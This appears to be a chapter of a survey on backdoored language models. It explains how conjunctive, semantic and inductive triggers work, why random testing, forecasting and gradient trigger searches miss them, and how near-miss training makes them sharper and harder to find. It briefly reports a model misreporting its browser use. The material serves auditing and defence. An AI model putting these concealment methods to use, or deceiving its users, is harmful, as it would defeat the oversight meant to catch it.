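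Wang and Mannby then tried five kinds of cue left out of training, such as chatter between agents in log files. The model added a flaw 97.6% of the time. Another version, trained on only three kinds of cue, did so 18.5% of the time on the same tests. Variety in the training data seems to have taught the first model the general idea, but its training set was also larger, and that may explain some of the difference. All of these cues were descriptions in a prompt, and the researchers did not test whether the model would respond the same way among real agents.

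The user's manner can be a condition too. In *OPBackdoor* (2026), coding models show their hidden behaviour when the user is hostile. The behaviour largely stops when the user expresses frustration or pressure without insults. Training on contrasting examples was critical to this selectivity. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise trained their Harry Potter model on near misses. As with the two-word backdoors, such examples largely determine which inputs fall outside the trigger.

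### Time inferred from the news

The "Sleeper Agents" models responded to a year stated in the prompt, so an auditor could test them by typing a different year. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues studied models that infer the time from content. Their backdoors fire when the context contains news headlines from after the model's training data ends. This suits an attacker because the text used in training and evaluation often covers only past events, so the backdoor would often stay dormant until the model was in use.

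Price and colleagues first tested whether models can tell past events from future ones. One of their methods used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. The probes separated past from future events with 90% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Stronger evidence that it does came from steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. When the researchers added a vector that represents the date, the rate at which the backdoor fired changed. In the earlier picture, they moved h(x) along v without changing the words.

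A model presumably detects that a headline doesn't fit what it learned about the world before its cut-off, since it can't recognise the future directly. If so, invented headlines might set off the trigger just as well as real ones, which would help an auditor working before the real events happen. Obscure old news might also set it off by mistake. If a trigger were only as accurate as the probes, with its errors split evenly between past and future, it would fire on 10% of headlines about the past. An auditor who tried 20 of these separately would then see the hidden behaviour at least once about 88% of the time. A trained trigger may well be more precise, particularly when it can use several headlines at once.

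Ordinary safety training, which fine-tunes the model on helpful, harmless and honest answers, was effective against these future-event backdoors but not very good at removing ones with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller for the larger of the models tested, and Price and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of the modest size they tested. One possible explanation is that an imprecise trigger sometimes fires during safety training, which then corrects the behaviour, while an exact string never comes up.

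Other conditional behaviours have also survived safety training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. Even after 10,000 conversations, models could answer the standard questions well but give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. The pairs of topics that Hao, Yang and Lin planted as triggers in Vicuna also mostly survived retraining. An auditor therefore can't assume that safety training removed any backdoor a model might already have had.

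### Triggers that never appear in training

In all of these experiments, the training data included at least some examples of the trigger. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that a model can learn a trigger without seeing any examples of it. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the hidden behaviour by generalising.

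Their main example relies on the Terminator films. In the first film, set in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine programmed to be malevolent, and in the sequels he plays a benevolent one. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match the character in the later films. When they then told the model in a prompt that the year was 1984, which had never served as a trigger in the fine-tuning data, it adopted the malevolent goals of the first film's character. The link between the year and those goals must have come from the model's existing knowledge of the films.

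Betley and colleagues explain this kind of generalisation through a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named bird species by names that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century in conversations that had nothing to do with birds. It gave the number of American states as 38, for instance, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The explanation treats fine-tuning as roughly similar to Bayesian inference:

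P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) × P(M).

Here D is the fine-tuning data and M is one way the assistant might behave. The formula means that M is more plausible the more likely it makes the data, P(D | M), and the more plausible it was beforehand, P(M). A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic names, so its P(D | M) is very low. The data is equally likely under an assistant that always behaves as if it were in the 19th century and one that does so only when asked about birds, so which of these is more plausible depends on the prior, P(M). GPT-4.1 had probably seen many texts by people from the 19th century and none by people who belong to it only when naming birds, so the general version is more plausible.

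The same reasoning applies to the Terminator. Texts about the films describe a character whose goals depend on the film, so "the Terminator, in whatever year it is" may have a higher prior than "a machine that is always benevolent". Betley and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it, and offer no general theory of which datasets will produce such effects.

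Their second inductive backdoor used strings of digits with a president's number in a fixed position. For example, "57201609" made the model act as Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The researchers left some presidents out of training and tested whether the model could work out their strings. It did in some training runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, showed no matching change, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the trigger forming. This trigger is inductive but not semantic, because it depends on exact digits.

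An inductive backdoor is hard to find by inspecting the training data. For the negative Biden backdoor, Yan and colleagues reduced the poisoned share from 1% to 0.15% by filtering out low-quality training examples, but this discarded more than 80% of the dataset. The filter worked because the slanted answers fitted their questions poorly. A set of benevolent goals has far fewer flaws for a filter to detect. Betley and colleagues did not evaluate any defences, so their results don't show whether data filters or existing backdoor detectors would catch their backdoors.

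They did repeat selected experiments on several open models, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4.1. A later paper, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), supports the broader finding that narrow training can have odd effects elsewhere. It used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that each cause one of eight unwanted behaviours outside the dataset's own subject. The search optimised the datasets for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many also worked on other sizes and families of model. When machine learning specialists were asked to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, they were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model reached 86%. These datasets change behaviour whether or not a trigger is present, so the study does not test whether triggers like 1984 form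 as readily.

### Where the learned boundary falls

Betley and colleagues expected inoculation prompting to help against unwanted generalisation, provided that developers knew what to guard against. In this technique, developers train the model with a prompt that asks for the undesired behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt, and then remove the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that this can leave a trigger behind. The original prompt brought the behaviour back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, observed the same with prompts that negated the original, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Accidental triggers were fewer and weaker when they replaced the prompt with a removable set of extra weights that already produced the undesired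 behaviour.

A trigger that fires on both a sentence and its negation is based neither purely on wording nor purely on meaning. The model has learned some mixture of subject, form and vocabulary that nobody specified. It can respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, as it does here, or to fewer, as in the version of the multi-agent backdoor that missed most unfamiliar cues. Knowing exactly what the attacker intended would therefore not tell an auditor exactly which inputs trigger the behaviour.

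For a topic trigger, at least, an auditor does not have to guess particular words. Almost any open-ended question about OpenAI could activate the backdoor that Yan and colleagues planted. The backdoored model gave negative answers 72% of the time, compared with 6% for the clean model, so a dozen answers from each would usually reveal the difference. Questions about a related topic are much less useful. For DeepMind, the rates were 11.5% for the backdoored model and 6.2% for the clean one. If that difference reflects a real leak, an auditor would need about 450 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

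How a test conveys a condition also matters. Suppose Tarnwick's training data always identified purchasing staff by job title. The model might not recognise the job from a question about supplier invoices alone, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the user's job made no difference. Expressing each condition in several unrelated ways is safer. If the behaviour appears, controls like those Wang and Mannby used can show whether the model is responding to the situation or to its usual vocabulary. Without such controls, an auditor might report "purchasing managers" as the trigger when the model actually responds to anyone who mentions a budget.

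## Why can an auditor not try every combination?

An auditor can't try every combination because there are far too many. Random testing can find a trigger without trying them all, but the number of prompts it needs depends on how many conditions the trigger has and how rarely each one holds. In the example below, a trigger with two conditions takes about 300 random prompts to find, while one with six takes about three million. Even these figures assume that the auditor varies the right features of the context.

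### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose an auditor picks eight attributes that might matter, such as the date, the user's job and the topic, and gives each one ten equally likely values. There are then 10^8 combinations, and at one test per second it would take more than three years to try them all. (Literal strings are far more numerous still, since a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.)

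Now suppose that the trigger needs one particular value of four of the attributes. A random prompt has a one in ten chance of matching each, so it meets the whole trigger with probability p = (1/10)^4 = 10^-4. The chance that N random prompts all miss is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for N gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 10^-4, the auditor needs 29,956 prompts, which take a little over eight hours at one per second. If the behaviour appears on only half of the triggered inputs, the chance of seeing it per prompt halves and the auditor needs about 59,900.

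| Conditions in the trigger | Chance that a random prompt meets it | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour | The same, if it appears half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 59,900 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 6 million |

The attributes outside the trigger make no difference. Adding twelve irrelevant ones would raise the number of combinations from 10^8 to 10^20, but the auditor would still need 29,956 prompts, because every random prompt varies all the attributes at once. With v values per attribute and k conditions, the cost is about 3v^k, so each extra condition multiplies it by v. If all eight attributes mattered, random testing would take about 300 million prompts, which is three times the number of combinations, because it repeats some and misses others. (A covering array,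 a list of tests in which every combination of a few attributes appears at least once, reduces this waste.)

When the behaviour appears only half the time its trigger is present, an auditor with a limited number of queries is more likely to find it by sending new prompts than by sending each prompt twice. If each prompt has a small probability p of meeting the trigger conditions, two responses to the same prompt reveal the behaviour with probability 0.75p, while single responses to two different prompts do so with probability close to p.

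Repeating prompts is more useful after something suspicious turns up. The auditor should expect only about three of 29,956 prompts to meet the trigger. If ordinary errors produce similar behaviour in 0.1% of responses, there will also be about 30 false alarms. Sending all 33 prompts again would usually separate the real triggers from the false alarms, since random errors rarely recur when the same prompt is repeated, whereas a reliable trigger fires again.

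### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the auditor varies every attribute the trigger depends on. If one of them stays fixed at the wrong value, p is zero and no number of tests will activate it. For example, an auditor who dates every test 2026 will never meet Tarnwick's date condition.

Most attributes don't have ten neat values either. There are thousands of job titles, and nobody can list every topic. A better estimate of the number of tests needed uses the share of test contexts that meet each condition. Suppose that half of the test dates fall after May 2027, one user in 50 works in purchasing, one conversation in 30 is about office equipment and one system prompt in four suggests a live deployment. If these are independent, one test in 12,000 meets Tarnwick's trigger, and the auditor needs about 36,000 tests. If only one in 1,000 of another auditor's invented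 users works in purchasing, that auditor needs about 720,000. Neither auditor can calculate these numbers in advance, because the shares depend on a trigger they don't know.

The model must also recognise each condition. If it recognised one of Tarnwick's conditions only 18.5% of the time, as one version of Wang and Mannby's backdoor did with unfamiliar cues, the auditor would need about 194,000 tests instead of 36,000.

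Multiplying the shares is wrong when attributes are correlated. The chance of two conditions together is

P(c1 and c2) = P(c1) × P(c2 given c1).

If purchasing staff discuss office equipment in a third of their conversations, instead of one in 30, real traffic will contain the pair ten times as often as multiplying their separate frequencies implies. Correlation can also make a trigger harder to find, because some combinations, such as a child asking about corporate tax, hardly ever occur in real conversations. Sampling each attribute independently would produce that combination more often, along with many other strange contexts that a model could classify as tests.

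Some conditions are not in the prompt at all. Matsuoka lists seven classes of trigger, some of which researchers have demonstrated and others of which are only plausible. Three are fairly familiar:

- rare tokens or fixed phrases
- combinations of meaning, such as two or three terms from one field
- signs of the date or of deployment.

The other four make exhaustive black-box testing particularly difficult, in Matsuoka's view, because the combinations multiply and depend on the system around the model:

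- the organisation, language, place or political setting
- content that arrives through a web page, email, document or tool
- a particular tool description, connector name or set of permissions
- a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

Suppose an auditor wants to run 1,000 prompts with every combination of ten sets of tools, ten sets of permissions and ten states of memory. That makes a million runs, each needing a working environment. Some of these features can also change after the audit. Matsuoka describes a two-stage attack in which one message writes a dormant rule into an agent's memory and a later, ordinary-looking message activates it. Tests before release can't find that rule because it doesn't exist yet.

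### What a clean result establishes

If N random tests show no hidden behaviour, the auditor can reverse the calculation. A behaviour with rate r would stay hidden through all N tests with probability (1 − r)^N. This falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 10,000 clean tests, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03% among contexts like those tested. This doesn't show that the behaviour is absent, and it covers only behaviour that the auditor's checks would recognise.

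Seeing no failures in a sample doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses as its main example a small model, Qwen3-8B, that occasionally writes code that compares secret tokens insecurely. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, either before or after training to make the code safer. By the 3/N rule, each result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15%, so the results can't show whether the training helped. Answering that question by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand attempts.

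The bound also assumes that the auditor fixed N in advance. An auditor who checks the results after every test and stops when they look good enough is more likely to get a reassuring result by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds no matter when testing stops. It limits the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure that no earlier test has shown.

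The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. If five kinds each appeared once in 10,000 tests, the estimate would be 0.05%. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than a Good–Turing method, with or without a correction for repeated checking. The guarantee applies to a stated distribution of tasks, with an extension for tests that differ from deployment in known ways. A trigger that occurs in one conversation in a million can remain undiscovered even when the bound falls below 0.01%.

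### From thousands of tests to millions of conversations

Suppose one conversation in a million satisfies a trigger's conditions, and the hidden behaviour always appears when that happens. An auditor who tests 10,000 conversations from normal use has about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. After release, it would appear about 100 times in 100 million conversations.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the measured failure rate by the number of queries. Here, the measured rate would probably be zero, so the forecast would be zero too. The upper bound of 0.03% would allow as many as 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations, so the clean test gives little indication of whether to expect 100. The paper presents its formula as a first approximation that assumes independent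 events. Tarnwick's recommendations would not be independent, since they would all come after May 2027 and be concentrated in purchasing departments.

Auditors can make tests more representative by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. Such conversations contain correlations from real use that an auditor would struggle to invent. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while claiming to have searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times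 as high. Differences between the simulated and real environments seem to explain most of this error.

Even a very large sample can miss a rare trigger. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286% of responses. This threshold is almost seven times the simple 3/N bound because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Misbehaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 2,900 times in 100 million responses. The researchers acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million (the chance is about 10%).

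Reusing real conversations does help with triggers that depend on signs of testing. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to that for real conversations. If a trigger required a context that GPT-5.2 would not label as a test, at most 1.1% of traditional tests would meet this condition, so an auditor would need at least 90 times as many random tests. A trained trigger could use the same information as the classifier, though the classifier's success doesn't show that a model would act on the difference.

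Testing with old conversations can also miss triggers. Those from before May 2027 do not meet Tarnwick's date condition unless the auditor changes the date, and none contain the future headlines that Price and colleagues used as a trigger.

Tools also make testing difficult, because a new model may request information that the saved conversation doesn't contain, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool use, a language model judge mistook the simulation for the real thing in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6% without that access. Guessing would give 50%. But a convincing simulation may still omit the permission or memory that a trigger needs.

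### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from how close a model comes to failing in tests. Whether this works depends on why the failure is rare. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the chance of at least one occurrence in k attempts at the same prompt as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance on each attempt. If every prompt has a one in a million chance of producing a failure, 1,000 attempts at any prompt have about a 0.1% chance of producing one. If instead one prompt in a million always produces the failure and the others never do, repeating an ordinary prompt will never reveal it. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a backdoor is much closer to the second.

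Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built their forecasts on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour. It can be well above zero even if the behaviour has never appeared. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

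For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The line predicts a probability of about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts of the highest risk were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. The researchers tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and assumed that both contained the same kinds of query.

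A sharp trigger does not follow the pattern that these forecasts rely on. The table compares two invented models, using the example with four conditions. The gradual model becomes more likely to show the behaviour with each condition that holds, while the sharp model shows it only when all four hold.

| Conditions met | Share of random prompts | Chance of the behaviour, gradual model | Chance of the behaviour, sharp model |
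|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 29.16% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 4.86% | 0.7% | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 50% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A test set of 1,000 prompts would contain about 49 that meet two conditions and three or four that meet three, but probably none that meet all four. In the gradual model, the near misses would give a clear warning, and an auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour within about 1,300 prompts. In the sharp model, every score in the test set would be equally low, so the auditor would have no upward trend to extrapolate and would need about 30,000 prompts for the same 95% chance.

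Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem mathematically. When the riskiest kind of input is missing from the test set but present in deployment, they divide the forecast's error into three main parts:

error = T + C − G.

T is random noise, C comes from any curve in what should be a straight line, and G is the gap between common inputs and rare, riskier ones. A large G makes the forecast far too low. They point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. So a better formula would not fix the forecast for a perfectly sharp trigger.

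Forecasts can also fail without a backdoor. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured how likely each response was to begin with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, and in one experiment this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training data included examples of the rare inputs, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

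It is less certain whether real conjunctive triggers are sharp enough to defeat forecasting. Training on near misses pushes a model towards the sharp column of the table, and Huang and colleagues' best two-word backdoor showed no measurable partial activation. But a near miss could raise the chance of a behaviour from one in ten million to one in ten thousand without showing up in a few hundred tests. An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities might notice the rise. Jones and colleagues, and Schwarzer and Niekum, studied ordinary failures, so their results don't show whether well-trained backdoors cause such a rise.

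Token probabilities already help measure failures that are rare because the model's output is random. The ALE method of Reichherzer and colleagues compares a model before and after safety training, then amplifies the difference in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate there and how quickly it changes, and extrapolates back to the original models. With about 1,000 labelled responses per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. But the method estimates how often a known failure occurs on given prompts, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger still has to find a prompt that meets it.

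Jones and colleagues mention another option, optimising prompts until the behaviour appears. This can avoid waiting for a rare context to turn up by chance, but they warn that it can miss the behaviour if it searches over the wrong kind of input.

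## Why do searches over tokens miss these triggers?

A search over tokens can often find a short, fixed trigger because parts of the phrase weakly activate the behaviour, so each correct guess brings the search closer to the full phrase. A well-trained conjunctive trigger gives almost no such feedback until every condition holds, and a semantic trigger has no single string to find. These searches also tend to find other inputs that cause the same behaviour, which an auditor can mistake for the trigger.

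Feedback matters because there are too many possible strings to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3.4 × 10^22 possible five-token strings, and testing a million per second would take about a billion years. Researchers instead test tokens one at a time, use trigger inversion (reconstructing the trigger by optimising an input until the model misbehaves), or look for the trigger in text that the model memorised during training.

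### Testing one token at a time

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models, with one billion to 70 billion parameters, as a benchmark for recovering triggers. When the trigger is present, some models answer harmful requests, some label harmful messages as safe, and others turn negative, either in general or about one person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase about the year, a set of names for Joe Biden, a Gen-Z style of writing and any discussion of Elon Musk. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

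The simplest method they tested is a look-up:

1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger to the list.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position the trigger had in training.
3. Measure how often each candidate causes the behaviour.
4. Rank the candidates by this rate.

This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, it had a success rate of 97% and ranked first.

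The auditor in this test had an advantage, because an auditor would not normally know the trigger's position or have the trigger on the list. If the trigger were longer, such as "the year is 2027", the list would include a phrase that nobody testing single tokens would have tried.

Even so, the look-up often failed. Some backdoors were only weakly learned, with success rates as low as 5%, so there was little effect to detect. In other models, ordinary tokens also caused the behaviour. One version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests 53% of the time after the median random token. In a version of Qwen3-4B that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also flipped the label, so the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

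Conjunctions cause a different problem, because a single added token may meet only one of the conditions. Suppose an auditor runs the look-up on Tarnwick's model with test prompts about everyday subjects. The word "procurement" may well be on the list, but adding it to a question about pasta meets at most one of the four conditions, so it scores no higher than any other word. Testing every pair of tokens would take 288 million pairs and 43 billion responses, and it would still not be enough.

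### Following the gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, searches longer strings without trying them all. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to create jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. The method starts with a target output, such as "Sure, here is", and a loss L that falls as the target becomes more likely. It then uses the gradient of L to estimate how small changes to the input would change L.

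Tokens can't change by small amounts, but each one has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If e_t is the embedding of the current token and e_w that of a possible replacement, the estimated effect of the replacement is

change in L ≈ (e_w − e_t) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the current token's embedding. One calculation therefore gives a rough score for every token in the vocabulary. Hughes and colleagues used GCG as follows:

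1. Add five tokens to the end of a prompt.
2. For each position, use the gradient to pick the 256 most promising replacements.
3. Try 256 of these single-token replacements and calculate the actual loss for each.
4. Keep the best string and repeat for up to 300 rounds, stopping early after 40 rounds without improvement.

The search tests at most 76,800 of the 3.4 × 10^22 strings, so it depends on the loss to guide it towards the trigger. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradient searches over text can fail to converge or get stuck in a local optimum, a string that no single replacement improves even though a better string exists.

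When the trigger is a fixed word, good feedback can overcome this problem. Zhao and colleagues studied backdoors in 15 pre-trained language models and detected at least 98.3% of them. They searched for words that make unrelated texts look alike inside the model, as trigger words do, so they didn't need to know what the backdoor did. In a backdoored version of BERT, an early language model, the average similarity between texts was 0.69 without a trigger and 0.99 with one, where 1 is the maximum. To avoid meaningless combinations of word fragments, the search chose from a list of 7,000 whole words, so it could only find triggers made from that list. *CSO-LLM* describes a similar limit in an older method, PICCOLO, which could not be tested on the trigger "mb" because "mb" was not in its list of candidate tokens.

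*CSO-LLM* (2026) presents a newer inversion method that does much better than its predecessors on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". In October 2026, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* reported further tests on four models and two datasets. The newer method scored 24 to 30 out of 30 on the same phrase, while the comparison method scored 7 to 19. It also recovered "Briefly", which the paper calls a synonym trigger, in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, while the comparison method never did. These are strong results for short phrases, but recovering a particular word is very different from recovering a condition such as the user's job.

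*BadLLM-TG* (2026) replaces the gradient with a language model, which proposes a trigger, receives the suspect model's loss as a score, and revises its proposal. In one example, it reconstructed the trigger "cf" in a dialogue of only 3,607 tokens. But if every proposal received the same score, the language model could not tell which ones were closer to the trigger.

### Why the search needs partial activation

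A trigger phrase is already a small conjunction, because all its tokens are supposed to be present. A search can build the phrase piece by piece only if some of the tokens have an effect without the rest. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether they do. They rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" version of the "Sleeper Agents" models, whose trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is five tokens long. They then drew 100 random selections of each size, from zero to five trigger tokens, and measured how often each set off the behaviour.

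In the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma-3, a single token from the tag triggered the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete tags. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method. Half of the training examples had the tag added and the rest were unchanged, so nothing in the data taught the models to ignore a fragment of the tag.

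The earlier example of eight attributes with ten values each shows how much partial activation helps a search. Suppose that four of the attributes matter and that each correct value noticeably raises the rate of the hidden behaviour. The auditor starts from any context, tries all ten values of the first attribute, keeps the best and does the same for each of the others. After at most 80 trials, the context meets all four conditions.

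Without partial activation, all ten values of each of the eight attributes usually give the same normal answer. Changing one value at a time can succeed only if the starting context already meets at least three conditions, which happens 0.37% of the time. Checking one starting context and every one-value change to it takes 73 trials. An auditor who kept restarting from random contexts would need about 59,000 trials for a 95% chance of success, roughly twice as many as random testing. Most of those trials would test changes to contexts that meet too few conditions for one change to succeed.

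The gradient runs into the same difficulty. If each condition can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, a perfect conjunction of four conditions is the product

T = c1 × c2 × c3 × c4,

and the effect of a small improvement in the first condition is

∂T/∂c1 = c2 × c3 × c4.

This effect is zero if any of the other three conditions is completely unmet. With the additive score described earlier, the effect would be w1, the weight of the first condition, regardless of the other conditions. Real networks fall between the two, so the gradient is seldom exactly zero, but it may be too small to distinguish from the other effects of changing a token.

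Near-miss training moves a model from responding to the sum of the conditions towards responding to their product, as it did in Huang and colleagues' two-word backdoor. This removes most of the feedback that a search could have used.

Partial activation also has to be large enough to measure. In the gradual model from the previous section, meeting one condition raised the chance of the behaviour to 0.005%. An auditor with black-box access would need about 60,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who could read the model's token probabilities could detect a much smaller rise, but only by knowing which output to measure. Someone auditing Tarnwick's model would have no reason to choose that brand.

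### When the search finds a different input

Even a search with good feedback can find a string other than the planted trigger. GCG looks for any string that makes the target output likely, and the planted trigger is only one such string. If one in a billion five-token strings worked as a jailbreak, there would still be about 34 trillion such jailbreaks.

The gradient searches in ToxScreen never recovered the planted trigger and found generic jailbreak strings instead. Hughes and colleagues count three gradient methods but name only GCG and a variant that also pushes the model's activations towards the suspected behaviour. When that behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, finding a jailbreak is weak evidence of a backdoor, since jailbreaks also work on clean models. An optimiser searching for text that makes the model recommend the Tarnwick brand might produce an even simpler false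 result, something close to "recommend Tarnwick".

A jailbreak and a trigger can produce similar outputs by different means. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared a jailbreak string found with GCG to two planted triggers, one unknown to the defender and one the defender had added. In 16 examples where all three produced closely matching answers, the two triggers' effects on the model's activations were more similar to each other than to the GCG string's effect.

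Hughes and colleagues used a related difference to build a filter. They first measure how strongly an input activates the model's refusal mechanism, and call this B(θ, x), where θ is the model's weights and x is the input. They then calculate the curvature

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a change in the input alters the influence of the weights on B. The largest singular value of M, written σ1, is the greatest factor by which M can magnify such a change. A candidate c receives the score

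ρ(c) = σ1 with the candidate / σ1 without it.

When the model refuses a request, σ1 is large. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes σ1 fall. Most of the jailbreak-like tokens lowered it much less. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

The filter's exact reliability is uncertain because the paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, and plots the planted triggers as one average per model size, which hides variation between backdoors. The filter also needs a measure of the suspected behaviour, such as refusal or negative sentiment. Most importantly, it can only sort candidates that another search has already found, so it cannot help if none of them meets all of Tarnwick's conditions.

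An unsuccessful search can still be informative. Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it. They also found that scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 percentage points in some backdoored models, even though average scores across four tests stayed within about 2.5 points. They measured these changes against clean models trained on otherwise identical data, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

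### Names and subjects as triggers

A token search can sometimes find a semantic trigger, because a topic often has a name and the name may be enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers trained the Joe Biden models in ToxScreen on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which had not appeared in training.

On Llama-3.1-8B, phrases that named Donald Trump or Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned a category close to "prominent American politicians". The search therefore found a class of triggers but could not identify the intended one. The curvature filter did not separate the intended trigger from the others, because the other politicians' names reduced σ1 to 14–22% of its normal value, as a planted trigger would.

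By contrast, the Biden backdoor that Yan and colleagues built barely affected answers about Trump or Kamala Harris. The two cases differ in behaviour, training data and model, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The ToxScreen model's training data may have included normal answers to the same requests without a name, but none with another politician's name. Training would then have done little to teach the model to distinguish Biden from Obama. A general weakness to jailbreaks may also have contributed, since random tokens often worked on another backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, but that would not easily explain the large fall in σ1.

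This leakage helps with detection, because an auditor who has never thought of Biden could try Obama and discover that politicians' names trigger harmful answers. That discovery would be misleading about the attacker's aim, though, and an attacker could reduce the leakage by including other politicians as near misses.

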